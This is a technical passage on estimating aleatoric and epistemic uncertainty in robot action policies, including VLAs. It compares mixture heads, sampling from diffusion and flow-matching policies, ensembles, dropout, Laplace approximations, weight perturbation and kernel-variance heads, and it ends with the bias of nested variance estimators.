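(Policies that output action tokens are a similar case. The token probabilities give the variance of a single number by the same kind of sum, with one term for each token value. In a chunk, later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the variance of the later actions usually requires sampling.)

### Whether the spread between components is epistemic

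The two parts of the mixture variance look just like the aleatoric and epistemic terms. In an influential paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017) apply the law of total variance to a single mixture network. They call the spread within components aleatoric and the spread between components epistemic, and present this as a way to get both from one run, without sampling.

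The algebra is correct, because the law holds for any way of grouping the actions. But Choi and colleagues group them by mixture component, whereas the split in the previous section groups them by set of weights. All the components belong to one set of weights, so the spread between them is part of $\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)$. Suppose several mixture networks have all learned the same two routes around the bottle:

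| Quantity at the bottle | Name in Choi and colleagues | Name in the split over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within components, 0.25 cm² | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| Spread between components, 100 cm² | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Spread between the networks' means, 0 cm² | Not computed | Epistemic |

Calling the 100 cm² variance aleatoric fits the usual definitions, because more demonstrations at the bottle would not change it, whereas they should reduce epistemic uncertainty.

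The 2017 paper is inconsistent about which kind of uncertainty a choice between two good options produces. It describes a driver behind another car, with both sides free, as a case of high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. One of its experiments imitates this choice by training a network with ten components on data from a function $f$ and its mirror image $-f$. The spread was low within components and high between them, which under the paper's own labels means low aleatoric and high epistemic uncertainty.

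Some evidence supports reading the spread between components as epistemic. When Choi and colleagues removed all the training data from one quarter of the input space, the spread was high there. Components that give similar predictions where there is data can give different ones where there is none, somewhat like the members of an ensemble. *Where to Measure* (2025), a paper on sensor placement, adopts this reading and calls each component a local hypothesis. But the spread is large both where data is missing and where there are several valid actions, and the split is supposed to separate these two cases.

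The paper's driving experiment also leaves the question open, because either quantity could trigger a useful fallback. A simulated car on a stretch of US Highway 101 switched to a cautious rule-based controller whenever the spread between components passed a threshold. Its collision rate was 0%, compared with 7.55% for the same network without the switch. A version that switched on the spread within components also had no collisions, but it drove more cautiously, with 0.09 lane changes per run instead of 1.62. An algorithm generated the demonstrations, and they may contain fewer left-or-right choices than demonstrations from a group of human drivers would.

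Both conventions remain in use. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) and *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (2021), both about self-driving cars, use Choi and colleagues' labels. *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (2021) treats several distinct outcomes as a special kind of aleatoric uncertainty, and *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) does the same for VLAs.

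Whether a reported "epistemic" variance is really epistemic therefore depends on what the outer variance is taken over. If it is taken over the component index of one network, a robot that stops when this number is high will stop at the bottle, and collecting more demonstrations there won't change that. To get the split from mixture heads, one first computes each network's overall mean $\bar\mu$ and full variance. The average of the variances across networks is then the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. Matching components across networks doesn't work in general, because component 1 may go left in one network and right in another.

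The variance between mixture components and the variance within them are still worth logging separately. A large variance between components with little variance within them suggests a choice between distinct routes. The robot can then commit to one route by using the mean of the component with the largest weight, as Choi and colleagues do.

### Sampling from flow-matching and diffusion policies

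A flow-matching or diffusion policy has no variance output, so the standard method is to run it $S$ times on the same observation with the same weights and fresh action-generation noise each time:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(a \mid x, \theta) = \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (a_s - \bar a)^2 , \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s .$$

Some diffusion samplers also add noise during the denoising steps, and that noise has to be drawn anew for each sample. The solver and the number of steps should match deployment. Saied and colleagues note that the small number of steps used in practice, four or five for the VLAs they study, can change the distribution of the final actions.

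The repeated runs don't need to repeat the whole computation. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, process the images and the instruction once, store the result, and rerun only the part of the network that turns noise into actions. They measure the scatter in the gripper's displacement, using only the actions that the robot will execute before it predicts again. When the scatter is small, the robot executes the mean of the samples, which is reasonable because they nearly agree. When it is large, on about 30% of predictions, the policy looks more closely at part of the image and predicts again. Their score would need changing for the variance split because it averages standard deviations, which don't add up the way variances do.

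Sampling is still slow. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a VLA called π0.5 took 68 milliseconds to sample one chunk and 583 milliseconds to sample twenty on a data-centre GPU.

Their own method needs only one chunk and takes 204 milliseconds, but it measures something narrower. It uses a formula that *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) derives for flow matching. Let $a_\tau$ be the partly formed chunk at flow time $\tau$, where $\tau = 0$ is pure noise and $\tau = 1$ is the finished action, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the velocity with respect to $a_\tau$. Then

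$$\operatorname{Cov}(a \mid a_\tau, x) = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau}\big[I + (1-\tau)J\big] .$$

This is the spread of the finished actions that are still compatible with $a_\tau$. For a learned velocity field it is an estimate. Ben-Ami and colleagues relate it to the full variance with another application of the law of total variance, this time inside one model:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(a \mid a_\tau, x)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid a_\tau, x]\big) .$$

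The method evaluates the formula at $\tau = 0.9$. By then, an action chunk at the bottle is clearly a left or a right pass, so the expected covariance contains only the jitter around that route. Nearly all of the 100 cm² variance is in the covariance of the conditional means, which the method leaves out. Both covariances are aleatoric in the split over weights.

Leaving out the choice of route can be an advantage. In a simulated task where a robot had to put two moka pots on a stove in either order, the scatter among twenty samples was much higher than in comparable tasks, while the one-chunk score was only modestly higher. The robot used each score to decide how soon to predict again. It succeeded in 75% of runs with either score, but needed 49 predictions per run with the one-chunk score and 58 with the scatter. The one-chunk score can't replace the aleatoric term, though, because it would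 be close to zero at the bottle.

Another shortcut is to train a small readout that predicts the sampled variance. Saied and colleagues collected action samples from two VLAs in 6,000 training situations and fitted readouts that predict the mean and variance of the actions from the policy's internal features. With Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the robot succeeded in 57.6% of simulated kitchen tasks when it drew actions from the resulting Gaussians, against 58.2% with the original policy. But the readout for that model systematically underestimated the largest variances, which an alarm depends on.

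### Samples that leave out a valid route

This assumes that the policy has learned both ways around the bottle. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this assumption on a task where a robot has to turn a T-shaped block by 180°, clockwise or anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in every training batch, so the data were exactly balanced, and trained ten diffusion policies from different random starts. Each policy collapsed to mostly one direction, which was not the same for all ten. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its dominant direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way in 50 runs.

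Zhang and colleagues also used a formula to compute a denoiser from the demonstrations, without training a network. It produced both directions about equally often, so the fault comes from what the networks learned, not from diffusion itself. *MOSS* (2026) likewise notes that distinct behaviours can merge or disappear in generative policies.

Such a collapse moves variance from the aleatoric term to the epistemic term. Suppose a policy passes the bottle on its preferred side 97.6% of the time. Its own variance is $400 \times 0.976 \times 0.024 \approx 9.4$ cm², and its mean is about 9.5 cm to that side. If half of the model draws prefer the left and half the right, the aleatoric term is 9.4 cm² and the epistemic term is 90.6 cm². The total is still 100 cm², but most of it is now epistemic, which suggests that more data would help even though the demonstrations were already perfectly balanced.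 Zhang and colleagues address the collapse by matching each demonstrated chunk with nearby noise instead of random noise during training. This raised the share of the less common behaviour by a factor of 6 to 14.6 on three simulated tasks.

It is unclear how often a current VLA should show two routes. Saied and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the sampled movements of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GR00T at 300 fixed observations each, and the fitting errors were small for both. The good fit could mean that most moments in a task have one sensible next movement, or that the policies have lost some of the alternatives. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) also questions whether generative policies learn several distinct actions on popular benchmarks.

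A policy can take different routes over a whole run even when the variance at each moment is small. Saied and colleagues constructed an example in which every action is Gaussian, yet 128 runs from the same starting point split around an obstacle, because small random deviations early on grow as the policy responds to them. $\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)$ covers only the next action or chunk, so a robot that predicts again every few steps may settle into a route without any one prediction having a large variance.

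### A learned variance for the velocity field

*LM-X* avoids repeated sampling by adding a variance output to the flow itself. For each element of the chunk, the network predicts a mean velocity $\bar v$ and a log variance $\rho$, and training minimises the Gaussian loss with the velocity in place of the action:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\, e^{-\rho}\,(\bar v - u)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\,\rho .$$

The target $u$ is the demonstrated chunk minus the noise. At the start of the flow, the network's input is the noise itself, so the only unknown part of $u$ is the chunk. At the bottle, a perfectly trained network would therefore predict a velocity variance of 100 cm² at the start of the flow, the same as the variance of the demonstrated actions.

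*LM-X* reports a different number. It keeps one starting noise fixed, starts the variance at zero and accumulates the velocity variance $\sigma^2$ along the flow. A step of length $\delta$ adds $\sigma^2\delta^2$, plus a term for how existing uncertainty changes the velocity. Ignoring that extra term, a constant velocity variance of 100 adds up to 10 over ten steps and to 5 over twenty. Because the total depends on the number of steps, it is not an estimate of $\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)$, and an alarm threshold chosen for one number of steps won't carry over to another.

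The loss also affects what the learned variance measures. *LM-X* builds on the method of Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman, who want the variance to measure only the error in the learned velocity, caused for instance by too little data or too small a network. Their loss includes a correction that, on average, removes the natural scatter of the targets. The *LM-X* loss has no such correction, so its variance includes both the network's errors and the scatter from left and right passes. *LM-X* states that its objective estimates the size of the residuals and does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

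The score tracks action errors. Across seven tasks on real robots, it identified chunks with unusually large errors with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.59, compared with roughly 0.1 for random scores. The same design without large-scale pretraining reached 0.49. Sudden rises in the variance preceded failures by 1.54 seconds on average, at a threshold that gave false alarms in 10% of successful runs. When the robot inserted a small part into a slot, the variance rose sharply as the gripper lined up and again as the insertion began. Small position errors matter a great deal at those moments, even in a task that the demonstrations cover well.

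## Drawing plausible models when the posterior cannot be computed

Estimating both terms of the split requires several model draws, and nobody can draw from the exact posterior of a large network. Engineers therefore approximate it with methods ranging from training several policies from scratch to adding random numbers to the weights of a single one. Which parts of the network a method varies matters as much as how much compute it uses. If a method keeps part of the network fixed, all draws share that part's mistakes, and the epistemic term can't include them.

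### Independently trained ensembles

The method that takes the most compute is to train the same architecture several times on the same demonstrations with the same training settings, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the demonstrations. Each trained network counts as one draw. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) reports that random initial weights and random shuffling were enough for good results in practice.

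An ensemble is not a sample from the posterior, because each training run optimizes the weights to fit the data well, whereas the posterior also gives some probability to weights that fit a little worse. In the toy policy, the one parameter $w$ is the probability of passing the bottle on the left. After two demonstrations on each side, the posterior probabilities of $w$ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are about 0.10, 0.79 and 0.10. The three mean actions are 8, 0 and −8 cm, so the epistemic term is 13.2 cm². But every ensemble member ends up at 0.5, which fits best, so the ensemble's epistemic term is zero.

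Random initial weights matter more where there is no data. Suppose a second parameter sets the reach to the far corner, and no demonstration reaches there. Training never changes this parameter, so each network keeps its random initial value. The networks then disagree about the corner, as they should, and by the right amount if the initial values follow the prior. If training also penalises large weights, this pulls the unused parameter towards zero in every network, and the disagreement disappears. In real networks, the amount of disagreement is somewhere between these two cases.

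### Bootstrap ensembles

Each network in a bootstrap ensemble trains on its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the original. With robot data it makes sense to resample whole demonstrations rather than single frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and leaving out one while keeping the next changes almost nothing. On average, a resampled dataset of the original size contains about 63% of the original demonstrations, some more than once.

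For the toy policy, resampling the four demonstrations may produce three passes on the left and one on the right, and the best fit is then $w$ = 0.9. Over all possible resamples, the fitted value is 0.1 or 0.9 with probability 5/16 each, which gives an epistemic term of 40 cm². The three approaches compare as follows:

| How the draws are obtained | Epistemic term, 4 demonstrations | Epistemic term, 40 demonstrations |
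|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 13.2 cm² | about 0 |
| Independent ensemble | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 40 cm² | 0.14 cm² |

The bootstrap term shrinks with more data, as an epistemic term should, but with four demonstrations it is three times too large.

Bootstrapping takes as much compute as an independent ensemble. It made performance worse in the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, and *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a comparison of uncertainty methods, reports no improvement. A likely reason is that each network misses more than a third of the data, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Neither paper's experiments included robot policies.

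### Ensembles fine-tuned from one policy

Pretraining a VLA several times is too expensive for most groups, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy several times on the same demonstrations, reshuffled each time. For SmolVLA, they fine-tuned each ensemble member for 30,000 steps on 1,437 demonstrations. When new demonstrations arrived, updating a second member took another 4,000 steps, or about 30 minutes on one GPU. Most of their experiments use only two members.

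Starting all members from the same weights limits how much they can disagree. In the toy policy, the unused parameter would keep its pretrained value in every member, so they would all agree about the far corner even if that value was very wrong. In a real network, fine-tuning on other situations also changes the reach to the corner, by an amount that depends on the order of the data. The members therefore differ in how they adapted to the new demonstrations, but share much of what the policy learned in pretraining. Römer and colleagues still found that two such members tended to disagree more on tasks where the policy failed more often.

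### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal activations to zero at every training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. Each random pattern of zeros, or mask, defines a slightly different network, which counts as one model draw. Haq notes that researchers interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference. Only the mask changes between draws, so they all share the same trained weights. An independent ensemble varies more, because separate random starts encourage the networks to settle in different regions of the loss landscape, as *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy paper, explains.

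The method needs no extra training if the policy was trained with dropout. Lee and Har point out that it can't be used directly on pretrained VLAs that were trained without dropout. An engineer could still switch dropout on in such a policy, but the network was not trained with missing activations, so the variance would partly measure how much dropout degrades the network.

The share of zeros, $p$, also affects the size of the variance. Suppose the last layer adds up contributions $c_i$ from many units to produce an action, and dropout scales up the surviving units to keep the average unchanged. The variance across masks is then

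$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2 .$$

When two units contribute 5 cm each, the variance is 5.6 cm² at a dropout rate of 10% and 12.5 cm² at 20%. The amount of training data affects this variance only by changing how much each unit in the trained network contributes.

A flow-matching policy calls its network about ten times to produce one chunk of actions, and standard dropout draws a new mask at every call. To sample a single model, an engineer has to keep the same mask for all of these calls and for every sample of action-generation noise. Otherwise the network changes while it is generating a chunk, and the variance measured within one model includes some of the variance between models.

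### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\theta^*$. Its covariance comes from the curvature of the training loss:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\theta^*, H^{-1}\big),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\theta^*$. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. If the loss stays flat, the variance is large.

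For example, a linear policy might have two features, one that is 1 when the cup is in the middle of the table and one that is 1 when it is in the far corner. Each feature's weight is the reach in centimetres for that position. The policy is trained on 100 demonstrations with the cup in the middle and none with it in the corner. The demonstrated reaches have a variance of 1 cm², and the prior variance of each weight is 100 cm². The curvature for the first weight is $100/1 + 1/100 = 100.01$, and its variance is the inverse, about 0.01 cm². Only the prior contributes to the second weight, so its variance stays at 100 cm². The epistemic term is about 10,000 times larger in the corner than in the middle.

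For SmolVLA's 550 million weights, $H$ would have about $3 \times 10^{17}$ entries. Römer and colleagues therefore applied the approximation only to the last layer and ignored correlations between weights. This layer turns the internal features of the action expert, the part of the VLA that generates the motion, into a velocity. The features are the same in every draw, so if the network represents a cup in the corner exactly like one in the middle, each draw gives the same velocity for both.

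Even this reduced version took Römer and colleagues about five hours per trained policy, ten times as long as fine-tuning a second ensemble member for one round on the same type of GPU. They fitted it for only five rounds, and its scores tracked task success less well than the ensemble's.

The curvature also has to come from the right data. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, trained a text classifier on newsgroup posts and then computed the curvature from one group of topics at a time. Relative to estimates from the full data, each version's uncertainty was lowest on the topics used to compute its curvature. Giving every weight the same variance matched the full-data estimates more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.979, against 0.920 to 0.962 for the versions built from one topic group. Someone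 who has a VLA's fine-tuning demonstrations but not its pretraining data could run into the same problem.

### Random changes to the weights

The way to get several networks with the least compute is to add random noise to the weights of one. Römer and colleagues tried this as a replacement for their second ensemble member. They added independent Gaussian noise to each array of weights, scaled to the spread of the values in that array. At a noise level of 0.1, an array whose values have a standard deviation of 0.02 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. They drew the noise once and kept it for all runs, including those used to set the alarm threshold.

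Lee and Har make the changes low-rank. For a trained weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_\text{in}$ inputs and $d_\text{out}$ outputs, variant $k$ uses

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \Delta W^{(k)}, \qquad \Delta W^{(k)} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_\text{in}}}\, A^{(k)} \big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\!\top} .$$

$A^{(k)}$ has $d_\text{out}$ rows, $B^{(k)}$ has $d_\text{in}$ rows, and both have $r = 64$ columns of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The constant $\sigma$ sets the perturbation's strength. For a matrix with 16,384 inputs and 2,048 outputs, a full perturbation needs 33.6 million random numbers, while the two factors need only 1.2 million. But the factored perturbation changes the layer's response along only 64 of the 16,384 input directions.

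In every transformer layer except the first, the method perturbs only the matrix that maps the wide middle of the feed-forward block back to the layer's normal width. The first layer stays unchanged to preserve the initial features. In the VLA π0.5, the perturbed layers are in the vision-language model, and the action expert keeps its trained weights. In OpenVLA-OFT, they are in the two vision encoders. The variants can therefore interpret the scene differently, but they all use the same weights to turn an interpretation into motion.

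The procedure for one episode is as follows:

1. Before the robot starts, draw four pairs of factors for every perturbed matrix. Together with the unperturbed policy, this gives five variants.
2. At each prediction, run all five on the same observation. If the policy is generative, give them the same action-generation noise.
3. Compute the variance of each of the chunk's $n$ numbers across the five predictions, and average these variances to get the score $s$. (For π0.5 in simulation, a chunk has ten actions of seven numbers, so $n$ is 70.)

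$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Var}_k\big[a_i^{(k)}\big]$$

4. Execute the actions of the unperturbed policy.

The factors stay the same throughout the episode, so each variant behaves like one consistent policy. If the program drew new factors at every prediction, the score would also jump around when nothing in the scene had changed. (For a flow-matching policy, this fixed-noise variance is not quite the epistemic term.)

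Keller and colleagues describe the method as perturbing hidden activations, but the formula perturbs weights. The two are related because changing a matrix by $\Delta W$ shifts the layer's output by $\Delta W h$, where $h$ is its input. If $h$ has a root mean square of 1, each output shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the rank of $\Delta W$. For π0.5 in simulation, $\sigma$ is 0.6 and $r$ is 64, so the standard deviation is 4.8. The formula corrects for the number of inputs but not for the rank, so using the same $\sigma$ with a rank of 16 would halve the standard deviation.

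### Why only the order of the scores can be used

A posterior gets narrower as demonstrations accumulate, but the strength $\sigma$ does not shrink with them because an engineer chooses it. Lee and Har tried several values on runs with known outcomes and kept the one whose score best separated failures from successes. This gave 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation and 0.1 for π0.5 fine-tuned on a real robot, so the variance of the weight changes was 36 times larger in simulation. The method requires no training, but choosing $\sigma$ requires some failed runs. On the real robot, they used ten failed runs and twenty successful ones.

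For small perturbations we can work out what $\sigma$ does to the scores. The entries of $\Delta W$ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of $\sigma^2 r / d_\text{in}$. Approximating the action as a linear function of the weights, which statisticians call the delta method, gives

$$\operatorname{Var}_k[a] \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{\ell} \frac{r}{d_{\text{in},\ell}}\, \lVert g_\ell \rVert^2 ,$$

where $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the action with respect to the $\ell$-th perturbed matrix. Doubling $\sigma$ therefore multiplies every score by four and leaves their order unchanged. Grünefeld and colleagues use the same argument to drop the constant altogether.

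The size of the variance therefore has no Bayesian meaning. If the perturbation variance is 2 cm² and the aleatoric term is 3 cm², one might report that 40% of the variance is epistemic. Doubling $\sigma$ would raise the perturbation variance to 8 cm² and the share to 73%, for the same policy, data and observation. An alarm depends only on how situations rank, so it can still use the perturbation variance if the ranking is right. With larger perturbations, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate and the ranking can change too.

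Getting the order right also depends on all perturbed weights being about equally uncertain. This assumption fails badly in the linear policy with two features, where adding noise of the same size to both weights gives the same variance for a cup in the middle and a cup in the corner, although there are 100 demonstrations of one and none of the other. Lee and Har argue that nearby networks should agree where the training data constrain the policy well. This may hold for a deep network if training makes its output insensitive to small weight changes on familiar observations, but the method does not guarantee it.

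Grünefeld and colleagues tested the equal-variance assumption on small synthetic regression problems, where they could approximate the posterior by lengthy sampling. The squared gradient norm had a rank correlation with this reference of 0.99 on a linear problem and 0.81 on a nonlinear one. A Laplace approximation reached 1.00 and 0.97. Assuming equal variances can give a useful ranking, but accounting for curvature improves it when the necessary data are available.

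### A posterior over functions

Keller and colleagues put the posterior on functions, so they don't need to draw weights. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel, $k(z, z')$, specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Before any data, the function's value has a variance of 1 everywhere. Each observed input reduces the variance there and nearby, but far from all observed inputs it stays close to 1. An ensemble's variance isn't guaranteed to behave this way, because random initial weights define a prior over functions only indirectly.

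The inputs here are embeddings, the internal representations that a trained policy computes from its observations. The policy stays frozen. Let $z$ be the embedding of the current observation and $Z$ the embeddings of $N$ observations from the training demonstrations, which Keller and colleagues call the support. The score is the conditional variance

$$u(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,\big(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

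$K_{ZZ}$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of support embeddings. The bandwidth $\ell$ sets how far a demonstration's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that acts as observation noise.

Suppose the embedding is a single number, with $\ell = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. A first demonstration has the embedding 0. For an observation at distance 1, the kernel is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so the score is $1 - 0.607^2/1.01 \approx 0.636$. The next table adds a demonstration at 2 and then one at 5, where the cup is in the far corner:

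| Demonstrations at | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.636 | 1.000 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.010 | 0.358 | 1.000 |
| 0, 2 and 5 | 0.010 | 0.358 | 0.010 |

The lowest score for an isolated demonstration is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, here 0.0099. Adding one demonstration in the corner lowers the score there from about 1 to this minimum as soon as the program recomputes the inverse, even if the policy has not improved yet.

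The formula contains no actions because, in a Gaussian process, the variance of the remaining functions depends only on where the observations lie. The observed outputs affect only the mean, as with any jointly Gaussian variables. Fitting the score therefore needs neither action labels nor gradient steps. At the bottle, the score is low whether the demonstrators all went left or half of them went right, because the training data cover the situation in both cases.

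Keller and colleagues built two such heads for SmolVLA. The first reads the final output of the vision-language backbone. It averages the representation of each camera image and of the instruction, appends the robot's state, and reduces the resulting 2,888 numbers to 512, which it rescales so that no direction dominates the distances. The bandwidth comes from the typical distance between a demonstration and its neighbours. The second head reads the action expert at the ninth of its ten flow steps, with the flow starting from fixed noise. Applying the same formula to a single input, such as the wrist camera's image, indicates whether that input is unfamiliar.

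### What the kernel head costs and what it leaves out

Keller and colleagues compared the GPU time needed by a head on the backbone, a head on the action expert, and a two-policy ensemble in a procedure that repeatedly collects demonstrations and fine-tunes the policy. Per round, the backbone head needed about one GPU-minute, the action-expert head 12, and the ensemble about 44, of which 35 went into fine-tuning the second policy and 9 into computing the scores. Over 15 rounds, the backbone head used about 15 GPU-minutes and the ensemble about 15 GPU-hours, including about four GPU-hours to train the second policy initially.

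Scoring 500 situations took 0.8 GPU-minutes with the backbone head and 38.8 with the ensemble. The gap can be much smaller during deployment, where Römer and colleagues' reduced version of the ensemble score adds only tens of milliseconds per prediction. But the kernel head still avoids training and storing a second policy, which saves more compute and storage as the VLA gets larger.

Its own compute requirements grow with the number of support observations. About 1,500, one per demonstration, are enough to score the start of a task, and fitting takes less than a second. To score later moments as well, Keller and colleagues included every tenth frame, which gave about 10,000 observations. The time for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of observations and the memory with its square, so much larger sets would need approximations.

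The score measures how well the training data cover an observation, as judged by distances in the policy's embedding. Keller and colleagues call it an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but it isn't the epistemic term itself. It lies between 0 and 1 and has no units of action, so it can't be added to an aleatoric term in cm². The score may rise when a red cup replaces the usual blue one, even if every plausible network would reach for it correctly. If the embedding maps a cup in the corner to the same point as a cup in the middle, the score stays low, although separately trained networks may disagree. A low score also doesn't show that the policy has learned the demonstrated action.

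### The methods side by side

Perturbing the weights avoids the extra training an ensemble needs, but saves hardly any time during deployment. On a robot running SmolVLA, Römer and colleagues measured 170 milliseconds for one prediction. Comparing velocities with a second ensemble member at one flow step added 32 milliseconds, and comparing them with a perturbed copy added 29. The perturbed copy must process the images and the instruction again because its vision-language backbone differs from the original. The epistemic term takes longer to compute than this comparison because each draw must generate complete actions. In the table, $M$ is the number of draws, including the original policy where the method uses it.

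| Method | Extra training | Extra inference | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | $M-1$ full trainings | $M-1$ policy runs | Initial weights, order of the data |
| Bootstrap ensemble | $M-1$ full trainings | $M-1$ policy runs | Choice of demonstrations, usually also initial weights and order |
| Ensemble fine-tuned from one policy | $M-1$ fine-tunings | $M-1$ policy runs | Order of the fine-tuning data |
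| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the policy was trained with dropout | $M-1$ policy runs | Which activations are zero |
| Last-layer Laplace | None, but a costly curvature computation | $M-1$ runs of the action expert | Last-layer weights, according to the curvature |
| Low-rank perturbation | None, but runs with known outcomes to choose $\sigma$ | $M-1$ policy runs (four with five variants) | Selected weight matrices, at random |
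| Kernel-variance head | None, but one pass over the support observations | One kernel computation, plus part of the action expert for the second head | No weights; the posterior is over functions of the embedding |

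## Computing the two terms from few models and few samples

The law of total variance gives the two terms exactly if we know every network's mean action and variance. In practice, we have perhaps two to five networks and a handful of sampled actions from each. Putting sample averages into the formula gives an aleatoric term that is correct on average and an epistemic term that is too large, because the random error in each network's mean is counted as disagreement between networks.

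### The nested estimator and its bias

The standard procedure has one loop inside another. For one observation and one number of the action, it works as follows:

1. Take $M$ model draws.
2. Generate $K$ actions from each draw, with fresh action-generation noise every time.
3. For each draw $m$, compute the sample mean $\bar a_m$ and the sample variance $v_m$ of its $K$ actions, with divisor $K-1$.
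4. Average the $M$ variances. This is the estimate $\hat V_\text{al}$ of the aleatoric term.
5. Compute the variance $S^2$ of the $M$ means, with divisor $M-1$. This is the first attempt at the epistemic term.

*Diffusion-BBO* (2024), a method for optimising unknown functions, uses the same scheme with diffusion models trained from different random seeds. Policies with Gaussian or mixture heads output their means and variances directly, so they don't need the inner loop and avoid its bias.

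The bias comes from step 3. The mean of $K$ samples misses the draw's true mean by a random error, whose variance is the draw's own variance divided by $K$. These errors differ from draw to draw and add to the real differences between the means. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, derive the result for simulations in general. In the terms used here, it is

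$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = V_\text{ep} + \frac{V_\text{al}}{K},$$

where $V_\text{ep}$ and $V_\text{al}$ are the true epistemic and aleatoric terms.

Suppose all networks have the same mean action, so the true epistemic term is zero, and each has a variance of 4 cm². With five samples per draw, the sample means still have a variance of $4/5 = 0.8$ cm² on average. More networks don't help, because they only make $S^2$ settle more precisely on 0.8. (Dividing by $M$ instead of $M-1$ would shrink both the bias and any real disagreement, by half when there are two draws. NumPy's variance function divides by $M$ by default and PyTorch's by $M-1$.)

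The bias can reverse the ranking of two situations by epistemic variance. At the bottle, where each network's variance is 100 cm², five samples per draw give a bias of 20 cm². In the far corner, where the true epistemic term is 0.667 cm² and the aleatoric term is 0.5 cm², the bias is only 0.1 cm². A monitor using the uncorrected estimate would tend to stop the robot at the bottle and let it continue in the corner.

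### The correction and why it can turn negative

Since we already have an estimate of the aleatoric term, we can subtract the bias:

$$\hat V_\text{ep} = S^2 - \frac{\hat V_\text{al}}{K} .$$

*Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (Goda, 2016) credits this estimator to Sun and colleagues and gives a version for unequal numbers of samples. The estimator is correct on average for any $K \geq 2$.

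The corrected estimates still scatter. If the true epistemic term is zero, $S^2$ falls below its average of 0.8 about half the time, and the subtraction then gives a negative number. With Gaussian actions, five draws and five samples each, this happens 57% of the time. A variance can't be negative, but replacing each negative estimate with zero brings back an upward bias, because it removes only downward errors. It is better to average the corrected estimates over the whole chunk first and replace the result with zero only if it is negative. An alarm that compares scores with a threshold can use negative values as they are.

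With five samples from each of five draws, the corrected estimate at the bottle averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 15 cm². Reducing the standard deviation to 0.67 cm², the size of the epistemic term in the far corner, would take more than 100 samples from each draw.

Goda also describes a way to avoid the subtraction. Each draw generates just two actions, $a_m$ and $a'_m$, with independent noise, and the estimate is their covariance across draws:

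$$\hat V_\text{ep} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (a_m - \bar a)(a'_m - \bar a') .$$

The two actions share only the network, so their noise cancels on average. This estimate can also be negative, and it has high variance when there are few draws.

Adding the two corrected terms is a safer way to get the total variance than pooling all the actions and computing one variance. The pooled variance with divisor $MK-1$ contains the full aleatoric term but only a fraction $(M-1)K/(MK-1)$ of the epistemic term, which is 5/9 for two models with five samples each.

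### How far off a variance from two networks can be

Even if we knew each draw's mean exactly, a few draws would determine their variance poorly. If the means follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the estimated variance, relative to its true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}} .$$

| Model draws | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the epistemic term | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

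With two draws, $S^2$ is half the squared difference between them. It is less than a tenth of the true variance about a quarter of the time and more than three times the true variance about 8% of the time.

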